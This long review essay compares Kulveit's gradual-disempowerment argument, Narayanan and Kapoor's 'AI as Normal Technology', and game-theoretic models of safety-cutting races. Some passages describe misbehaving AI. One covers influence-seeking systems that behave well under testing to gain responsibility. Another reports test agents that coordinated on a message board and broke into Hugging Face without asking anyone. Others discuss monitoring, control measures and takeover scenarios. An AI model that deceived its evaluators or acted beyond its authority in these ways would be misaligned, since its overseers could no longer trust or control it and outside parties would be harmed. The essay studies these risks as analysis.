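In a discussion of Kulveit's work, one reader objected that rich countries already support many people who produce nothing. Pensioners cost the state more than they pay in, and it doesn't abandon them. Another reader answered that those who do the work care about relatives who can't. Pensioners also vote. So states don't look after people only because they need their labor. But the other reasons depend on workers, officials and soldiers who have parents of their own, and an automated state would have far fewer of them.

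### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. They treat these as competing variants that spread from person to person. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, like a good recipe or a way of settling quarrels, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Both kinds need living people to carry them, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out with them or lose to healthier rivals.

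AI could remove that limit, because it can write the songs and sermons, choose who hears them, and form a growing part of the audience. The variants that do best may then be those that AI systems can easily reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile persona that called itself Sydney. People posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. Users could then bring out Sydney-like behavior in other companies' models with a few lines of prompting. The persona did little harm, but it spread to these models without their developers intending it.

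Manipulative content could also improve faster than people learn to resist it. People took decades to become wary of spam and addictive feeds, and AI could test thousands of slogans or conspiracy theories on an audience in the time it once took to test one. AI companions would add to the pressure by offering unlimited patience and affection, which most people can't get from others.

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence on the states they live in. For absolute disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues imagine ideologies that could spread even while openly hostile to human life, because they would no longer need human supporters to survive.

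*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the paper, accepts that this old limit on harmful ideas would disappear. The critic still expects people to control culture through what they choose to consume, as long as they have most of the money. In the critic's view, those whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who flourish. That seems plausible for harms that show within a few years. Copying offers less protection against a habit that feels good for decades, or one that almost everybody takes up at once, leaving few healthy examples.

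### From company profit to rules that favor replacement

People usually expect the economy, culture and the state to restrain one another, with governments regulating markets and voters restraining governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the influence these systems have on one another does not inherently favor human values and can also do harm.

Suppose an insurer employs 10,000 claims handlers at $60,000 each. AI replaces 6,000 of them, which saves $360 million a year before the cost of the software. The other 4,000 keep their jobs because the law requires a licensed person to approve every claim, which costs the insurer $240 million a year. If a $10 million lobbying campaign has one chance in ten of getting the rule repealed, its expected return is $24 million in the first year alone, so the insurer pays for it. The handlers' union, which would have fought the repeal, has already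 lost 6,000 members. Once the rule is gone, insurers that still use people have to charge more and lose customers. The insurer spends some of its savings on advertisements that portray human handlers as slow and biased, and some on lobbying against a tax on AI.

The tobacco industry similarly used its profits for decades to influence policy and public attitudes. But many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking, which suggests that protective influence can also prevail. Kulveit and colleagues show how a loss in one system can spread to others, but they don't show that harmful influence will usually defeat protective influence.

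They have a better argument about remedies. The natural response to lost wages is for the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer depend on them for revenue and so would have less reason to serve them. The economic problem would have become a political one. In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit calls this a shell game. Economists assume the state will handle the problem, people who study the state rely on democratic values, and those who worry about values hope for a solution from markets or regulation. He grants that each answer is reasonable alone, but objects that they all fail for the same reason, a declining need for people, and may fail together.

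### Why obedient AI would not be enough

In the insurance example, one AI system settles claims, another plans the lobbying, and a third helps a minister draft the repeal. All of them could be doing exactly what their users ask. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning each system with its designer's intentions is not enough, because society can drift away from what people want even when every system meets its specification.

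AI safety researchers often reply that sufficiently capable aligned AI will solve the problem. Kulveit responds that this depends on whose AI it is. The most capable systems will probably belong to large companies and governments, not to individuals. By the time those organisations build a superintelligence, years of using weaker AI will have changed how they make decisions and whose needs they take into account, and the new system will be aligned with the changed organisations.

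*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI. A newsroom whose reporters let an assistant choose the angle of each story might publish three times as much as its rivals. If the newsroom wins the readers, the assistant's choices will shape the news under human bylines, even when the reporters would have chosen differently on their own.

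### What owners, voters and honest advisers could do

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that human income need not disappear even if human wages do. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earn wages, competition among copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the copies, as in Hanson's economy, or a government could tax away more than half of the wages. Competition doesn't require AI to own property either, because an investor can let her AI trade without supervision and keep the profits.

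Like Hanson's reassurance, this helps owners much more than people who own little. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr says the richest 1% of American households hold about a third of the country's wealth and the bottom half hold 2%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*. If wages disappeared and income were distributed in proportion to current wealth, the bottom half would receive 2% of that income.

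The critic suggests that the state give everyone some capital, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. People would have an income that doesn't depend on a new government decision each year, though they would still depend on the state to respect their property. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, which was the richest class when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Even large holdings may therefore not preserve influence when growth is fast.

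The critic's main argument resembles Shulman's reply to Critch, that honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of a few large powers in time to make a deal. The critic assumes that researchers have solved alignment, and counts the heads of the leading AI companies as decision-makers too, making perhaps dozens in all. They face the same rivals repeatedly, which makes a stable deal easier to reach, and AI could help them negotiate it. The critic can't see how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of AI companies would then compete until they lost control themselves. They might automate nearly everything, but the critic doesn't count that as a loss, since well-aligned AI would often govern better than people do. A slow process would also leave time to respond. The critic guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either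 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The notes then try to build the best case for Kulveit's side, which requires a very multipolar world in which about twenty leading AI companies operate in several rival blocs and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for particular customers. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, so firms sell that. Honest AI remains available for a while, but people hear its warnings as attacks from a rival camp. The systems divert more than 99% of what they produce to ends that people don't value, though they aren't trying to seize power, and anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. Governments can't agree to stop because neither side's AI can verify the other's without inspecting its code and training data, which neither side will allow.

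The critic finds this scenario coherent and more convincing than expected, but still unlikely. It assumes that AI is somewhat misaligned and stays that way for years. The critic would expect millions of AIs researching the problem either to fix the misalignment or, if they were misaligned enough, to sabotage the work, which would be an ordinary AI takeover. In another version, alignment is solved, but companies choose not to make their AI truthful because the truth makes them look bad. This requires their own executives to go without honest advice too, though they would have good reason to want it.

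These objections considerably weaken the claim that everyone would lose influence, but barely weaken the claim that most people would. The critic accepts that most people could lose influence without anyone setting out to take power. The chance of everyone losing influence also seems to rise with the number of competitors, since twenty companies and five blocs would find it harder to reach a deal than two of each.

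*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes a different assumption of gradual scenarios, that AI will keep advancing unhindered while the society around it breaks down. A country with mass unemployment, for example, might stop building data centers or elect people who would stop their construction. That could give voters a chance to act while their votes still count. But it interrupts the process only if people notice the trouble early enough, and they may not, because relative disempowerment can look like prosperity.

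### Workers' share of income

Most of the measurements needed to test these claims don't exist yet, and the best data so far concern jobs and pay. Kulveit and colleagues would like to measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labor and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, and how much popular content it produces. They also suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still follow the law. Even for military AI alone, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that would define gradual disempowerment.

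American workers' share of income is at a record low. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows it falling from 66.2% of nonfarm business income at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Kulveit and colleagues call labor's share "remarkably stable" at around 60% for over a century. They use a different data series, so the levels aren't directly comparable, but a long decline fits poorly with their picture of a balance that only AI would upset.

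AI probably explains little of the fall so far. According to Barr, as reported by Asianet Newsable, the share was fairly steady for decades after the Second World War, began to decline in 2001, and dropped especially steeply over the past year. He attributes part of the decline to measurement problems and says AI has displaced relatively few workers. McGeever (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP at an all-time low*, names weaker bargaining power, technological change and globalization as the main long-term causes. Employers may also have kept more of the gains from rising productivity, but the economist Gregory Daco, cited by Roytburg (2026) in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI.

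Consumer spending is still about 70% of American GDP. McGeever notes that rising asset prices have supported it, that households are saving less, and that the wealthiest are probably doing most of the spending. So consumer demand, which is one side of Kulveit's argument, has not fallen yet, although this may be partly because of wealth that many workers don't have.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

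The most discussed evidence about AI and employment comes from the monthly records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used these records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. After allowing for changes that affected whole firms, they found a 16% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, while experienced workers' employment held steady.

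Their August 2026 revision puts the gap at 19%. According to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of jobs and grew by 10% in the rest. From a starting level of 100, that is 89 compared with 110, or 19% less. The gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, and wages changed little. Across workers of all ages, there was almost no gap between exposed and unexposed jobs. Jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures lost young workers, while jobs that people learn through practice did better.

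Brynjolfsson and his colleagues describe this but don't claim to have proved that AI caused it. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) sets out their checks. The gap remains when they leave out technology companies and computing jobs, and when they allow for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks when they take education into account, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the payroll sample shows larger differences than national surveys do.

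Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no effect of AI on recent graduates' unemployment in government survey data. Their unemployment rate in June to August 2026 was no higher than in earlier summers, and it hadn't risen significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people who hadn't been to college. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added almost two percentage points, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either. The study did find some link between unemployment in 2026 and jobs that people can do remotely, which points to a rival explanation.

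The two studies can both be right. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues count jobs by occupation, while Fairlie and Wu count people without work. A graduate who can't get hired as a programmer and becomes a site manager widens the gap between occupations without adding to unemployment. Workers adjusted to earlier machines by changing occupations in this way, but Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will eventually leave them no occupations to move to. So far, young workers' employment is growing in jobs less exposed to AI. If it began to fall there too, and older workers' employment also started to fall, the data would match that prediction much more closely.

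## AI as a normal technology: many developers and modest catastrophic risk

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to change society gradually, with many companies and states holding powerful systems, but they think people will stay in control. They made this forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out.

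Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe major technologies such as electricity and the internet, and they apply the word to AI systems far more advanced than today's. They reject the view of AI as something like a new species that decides its own future. They think AI does good or harm when people put it to use, and that adoption is slow enough for companies, courts and regulators to respond. They don't estimate the probability of catastrophe because they know of no record of similar events or precise model from which anyone could calculate it.

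### From a new method to a changed workplace

The forecast follows AI from methods to applications to adoption. A method is a general technique, such as the large language model. An application is a product built on it, and adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use that product. Diffusion is the wider process in which a technology spreads while organisations and laws change around it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk use programming as an example. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is the application, and early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. Later, software may become extremely personalised.

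Turning a method into a product takes time because the product has to be reliable as well as capable. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, since losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in more places and collect better data. But this process has taken over two decades, because the cars have to be safe enough at each stage before a company can put more of them on the road. Testing can also miss serious faults. Epic, a health software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

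An AI agent's small errors add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't repair its mistakes will finish a twenty-step job only 36% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's (2026) summary of a paper they co-wrote.

People also take time to change their habits. In a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

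Reorganising a workplace is slower still. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Other changes need laws or agreements that no single firm can make. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm this delay does.

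Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish access to AI from use of it. A new model can become available to hundreds of millions of people in a day, much faster than a new power station could supply that many. They think this instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but that it makes adoption feel much faster than it is, because people must decide about each new feature as soon as they hear of it.

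### Who supervises the machines

As AI takes over tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. Gwern's argument against tool AI seems to count against this, since a person who checks every action slows everything down. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a company whose staff must approve each step will either lose to a less careful rival or find its staff approving everything without looking.

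They therefore favor lighter forms of control. Monitoring software can alert a person when a system behaves oddly, and access rules can limit each system to the data and tools its task requires. Circuit breakers can halt a process that crosses a safety threshold. Regulators introduced such breakers for share trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

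Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far outperform people who have AI to help them, except in tasks like chess where fast calculation decides the result. They predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction matters more for safety, because an AI that could persuade its supervisors to do anything wouldn't need to defeat the technical controls.

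### Accidents, misuse, misalignment and slow social harm

The essay divides the dangers into accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and harm to society as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor place the main responsibility for preventing accidents on developers and the companies that deploy AI. They expect much of the incentive to come from customers, and they expect safety rules to fill the gaps.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the main defenses against misuse have to lie outside the model. Suppose a criminal asks an AI to summarize an employee's public posts and then to write her a friendly email about a conference. Neither request is harmful in itself, and nothing in them shows that the email will carry a link to a fake login page. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest marketers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whether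 a person or an AI wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was always either going to hit or not, and better measurements removed the doubt. They doubt the catastrophe will happen because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. A robot that steals paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly would be sent back for repair long before anyone let it run a factory.

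That works for systems that take instructions too literally. It works less well against Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which behave well in every early test because good behavior gets them more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for signs of deceit, and that the outside defenses against criminals also work against a misaligned AI. Whether this is enough depends on how good those inspections become, which we can't learn from their historical examples.

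The harms Narayanan and Kapoor take most seriously are inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. All of these come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. These harms overlap with gradual disempowerment, but Narayanan and Kapoor think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

### Why competition need not destroy safety

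In Critch's scenario, companies cut human oversight because rivals would otherwise overtake them. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such races to cut safety are common. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat lines and mines all went through them because workers and customers could be left to bear the cost of accidents. The races ended when regulation made the companies bear that cost.

Suppose a company can save $1 million by skipping a safety test, and skipping it causes $5 million of expected harm to other people. If courts make the company pay for a tenth of the harm, it comes out $500,000 ahead. If they make it pay for all of the harm, it loses $4 million. Inspections, licenses and safety labels can also discourage companies from skimping on safety where customers can't judge a product for themselves.

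Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars, where they think safety helped cause Waymo's success. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously, published safety data, and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its license and fell behind, and its owner decided to close the service. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber later sold it. Tesla, which critics accuse of testing on its own customers, was facing lawsuits when the essay came out.

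Four companies are a small sample. Road accidents are also unusually easy to punish, because a crash has a visible victim and a known manufacturer, and an official can take away the license. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, researchers still disagree about how much harm this did, and regulators have been slow to act. The losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe look much more like the harms of social media than like car crashes, because nobody can identify the day on which a newsroom's AI assistant harmed its readers.

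Liability also provides no extra deterrent once the damage exceeds what a company owns. A firm worth $10 billion loses as much from a $10 billion disaster as from a trillion-dollar one. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a very large company might destroy civilization along with itself, which is one reason they want power kept spread out.

Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for countries to neglect safety in a race with each other. A country that lets unsafe AI into its hospitals mostly harms its own patients. They compare this to nuclear power, which provoked a backlash in many countries but no race like the one for nuclear weapons. However, "AI as Normal Technology" leaves out military AI, so its argument doesn't cover war between rivals. It also says little about laboratories' safety decisions while developing models, because Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about careless deployment.

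### Many defenders or few owners

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends policies that build resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. This means finding flaws in hospital software before attackers do, screening orders for synthetic DNA, protecting whistleblowers, and having several regulators so that one agency's mistake doesn't determine all AI policy. The paper also supports making AI widely available, including through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

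The alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licenses, export controls or a ban on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the resulting concentration is itself dangerous. If ten thousand companies use one of three approved models, a flaw in any of the three exposes thousands of them at once. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at the approved companies would have the access needed to study the models properly. If one of the models leaked, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few other defenses.

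They updated the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They say AI has no equivalent, and that the public can get capabilities close to the best within months. To lengthen that delay, governments would have to control which models companies release and what researchers publish. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict encryption software in a similar way because criminals might use it. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled those restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

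Resilience is the better policy only if defenders gain at least as much from a new capability as attackers do, and if a single successful attack is survivable. The first condition has often held for software flaws, since the owner of a system can search it more thoroughly than an outsider can. It may not hold for biology, where anyone can be infected but a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. The second condition matters because even strong defenses can fail. Suppose criminals make 500 attempts a year and three independent defenses each stop 90% of what reaches them. One attack then succeeds every two years on average. Banks could easily absorb that much fraud, but an engineered pandemic every two years would be catastrophic.

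Finally, defenders have to act in time. If a restriction gives hospitals a four-month head start and they fix 10% of their remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed 34% when attackers get the same tools. At 50% a month, they would have fixed 94%. A short restriction therefore helps a society much more if it is already investing in its defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release could give defenders useful extra time. In May 2026, they were still waiting for concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which nearly everyone in the debate supports.

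"AI as Normal Technology" argues that spreading AI widely protects against monopolies and tyrants, but acknowledges that it would make an uncontrollable superintelligence harder to contain. It recommends spreading AI cautiously and being ready to change course.

### One attacker is enough

The journalist Derek Thompson admires the original essay and accepts that AI's economic effects have been slow. He is far less reassured about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that its makers didn't foresee.

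Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't need to retrain a workforce or wait for a committee's approval. They rely on defense instead. They point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years and are free to everyone. Defenders adopted them too, and software became safer. But for a time in the early internet, fifteen-year-olds could take down major websites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

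Slow diffusion may even increase the risk. If a hospital takes five years to adopt a new security tool that a criminal can adopt in an afternoon, the criminal has the advantage even when the tool itself favors defense. The prediction that AI will spread slowly through the economy therefore somewhat weakens the prediction about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two as largely separate arguments and say a reader can accept one without the other.

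### Machines that act without asking

One objection to comparing AI with electricity is that electricity cannot make plans. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) raises another, that AI is far less knowable than earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never claimed AI's effects were predictable. Cars and social media surprised people as well, and Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience partly because nobody can foresee every harm.

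An AI that takes the initiative is a harder case for this view. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, relays the journalist Ezra Klein's observation that the agents, which had set up a message board to coordinate, never asked a person whether they should.

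Narayanan and Kapoor's theory places the danger in deployment, but here an outside company suffered a break-in while the developer was still testing. Isolating the system, one of the ordinary engineering controls they recommend, also failed. They could reply that the fault came to light in a test, before anyone had put these agents in charge of something important. They write in their guide that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't "even seem particularly hard". The incident doesn't show that such control is impossible, but it makes their claim look too strong.

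### Fast adoption inside the laboratories

A company that builds AI can adopt it faster than a hospital can. Its staff understand the tools, they can test a piece of code within minutes, and few outside rules slow them down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't measure how much of the thinking behind its research the models did. Still, the change took little more than a year, while electricity took decades to change factories.

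In *AI 2027* the danger arises inside a company in this way, while the rest of the economy has barely changed. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI research wouldn't remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. A model can't gain ten years of hospital experience, or permission to run hospitals, by redesigning itself. This is a good reason to doubt sudden economic change, but a weaker answer to the danger of a system that causes harm without permission, for example by breaking into computers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

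### What they and the *AI 2027* team agree on

In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, wrote the first draft. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop where some of the group had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

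The central concept in the joint statement is what it calls strong AGI, meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, while being faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until something like that exists, and that it would not be normal if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Both think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. They also agree that AI might soon beat experts on most existing tests and still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

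Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* colleagues think companies could reach strong AGI by automating AI research, more likely than not within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would take long experience in the real world, which a laboratory can't speed up much, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years. Neither side considers alignment solved, and both want controls that would work on a misaligned system. But Kokotajlo's team expects those controls to fail once AI is far more capable than people, so they consider alignment essential.

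The two sides agree on policy more than their forecasts would suggest. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Neither would let current AI run critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centers, on its own. They also agree that it could be catastrophic if a company rapidly improved its AI in secret, which is a concession from Narayanan and Kapoor, who otherwise treat the speed of development as secondary.

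### The forecast in 2026

The share of American firms that use AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, based on a Census question that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok both discussed that August. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would be using AI by early 2031, though adoption often speeds up before it levels off. The figures fit slow diffusion well. But a bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that settles claims with one, so the figures don't measure how deeply AI has changed the firms that use it.

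AI capabilities have improved much faster. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the best score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September on the ARC Prize Foundation's standard setup. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if methods improve quickly, so these gains are consistent with their forecast, and test scores alone can't easily refute it. They say that neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should change many minds.

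Kapoor and Narayanan have slightly changed their account of what agents can do. In May, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, noted that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

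Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays also includes *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August. In the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. This supports the view that judgment is harder to automate than coding, though two cases are little evidence of how long that will remain true.

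A reader's comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan once said he would change his mind if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Agents can now write software for hours, but Luna, the agent in charge of a San Francisco shop, couldn't keep track of its own attendance policy.

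## Game-theoretic models of competition and safety cutting

Critch expects competition to erode human oversight, while Narayanan and Kapoor think races to cut safety end once companies have to pay for the harm they cause. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which assumptions each view needs. Safety cutting here means putting less time, computing power or care into safety to stay ahead of rivals. Each developer may dread a disaster and still cut safety, because a rival that takes fewer precautions would otherwise win the race.

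### A race with one winner

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model that several later papers start from. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

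A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case to follow is the one where every team knows every capability. Let ∆ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety below s − ∆, because it has to make up for its lower capability with fewer precautions. Winning that way is worth almost s − ∆ to it, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It therefore undercuts the leader if

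s − ∆ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > ∆/e.

If the leader has a lead of ∆ and the enmity between teams is e, the highest safety level it can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it is ∆/e, or 1 if ∆/e is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.7, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5, and it would prefer that to the 0.35 it gets if the leader wins.

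The overall risk is an average over all possible leads. With n teams, the lead has probability density n(µ − ∆)ⁿ⁻¹/µⁿ and an average size of µ/(n + 1). If µ is no larger than e, the probability of disaster is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

For µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 0.67 with two teams and 0.83 with five. If µ is larger than e, some leads are large enough for the leader to be completely safe, and the formula gains a term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 0.42 for two teams and 0.67 for five. Extra teams raise the risk because they reduce the average lead, from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five, which leaves the leader less room for safety.

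### More teams, more enmity and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't even know that. (They thought total ignorance was close to the real position in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be.) With µ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
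|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Its own capability | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Every capability | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

The race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team without this information chooses a moderate level of precaution, while a team that knows a rival is just behind drops nearly all its precautions. With enmity at e = 0.5 in the table, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, because a leader who is well ahead can see that it has room for precautions. At high enmity and a larger µ, it is safer for teams to know only their own.

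Lower enmity reduces the risk and leaves everyone better off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to calculate each team's expected payoff. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team's expected payoff is 1/6, but it would be 1/2 if both could commit to total safety. This is a commitment problem, since both would gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it. A windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to share enormous profits, would make losing less bad and so have the same kind of effect as lower enmity.

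An extra team sometimes makes little difference to the risk. This can happen when there are already many teams. With µ and e both at 1 and full information, a third team raises the risk from 0.67 to 0.75, but a twenty-first adds only about 0.002. It can also happen when disaster is already almost certain because capability hardly matters and precautions decide the race. At µ = 0.1, the risk is 0.97 with two teams and 0.98 with five. And if everyone can see that a newcomer ranks third or lower, the leader has no reason to react, because only the runner-up threatens its lead.

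More teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut safety under those conditions, and the strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the strongest of two. If all capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 10% to 22%.

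The model has one prize, one round and one possible disaster that hurts everyone equally. Later models change each of these.

### When the careless developer bears the harm

*To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) models teams that compete over many rounds of development, where the risk from skipping precautions falls only on the team that skips them. A safe team pays for precautions and moves more slowly, while an unsafe team moves faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains.

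Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and the prize is large enough that the cost of precautions hardly matters. Two safe teams split the prize and earn 0.5 each per unit of time. Two unsafe teams finish sooner and earn 0.75 each if they avoid a setback. If the chance of a setback is r, they earn 0.75(1 − r) on average, which is less than 0.5 when r is above a third. But an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe one, earning 1.5 if it avoids a setback. A team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe therefore expects to earn 0.25 by working safely and 1.125(1 − r) by working unsafely, so it chooses safety only if r is above about 78%.

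In this example, a rule that enforces safety helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%, where teams race although all of them would do better by being careful. Above 78% they are careful without the rule, and below 33% the rule would only delay useful products. The result for low risks holds only if a setback harms just the team that suffers it. If it could also kill bystanders, a 20% risk would be a strong reason to regulate.

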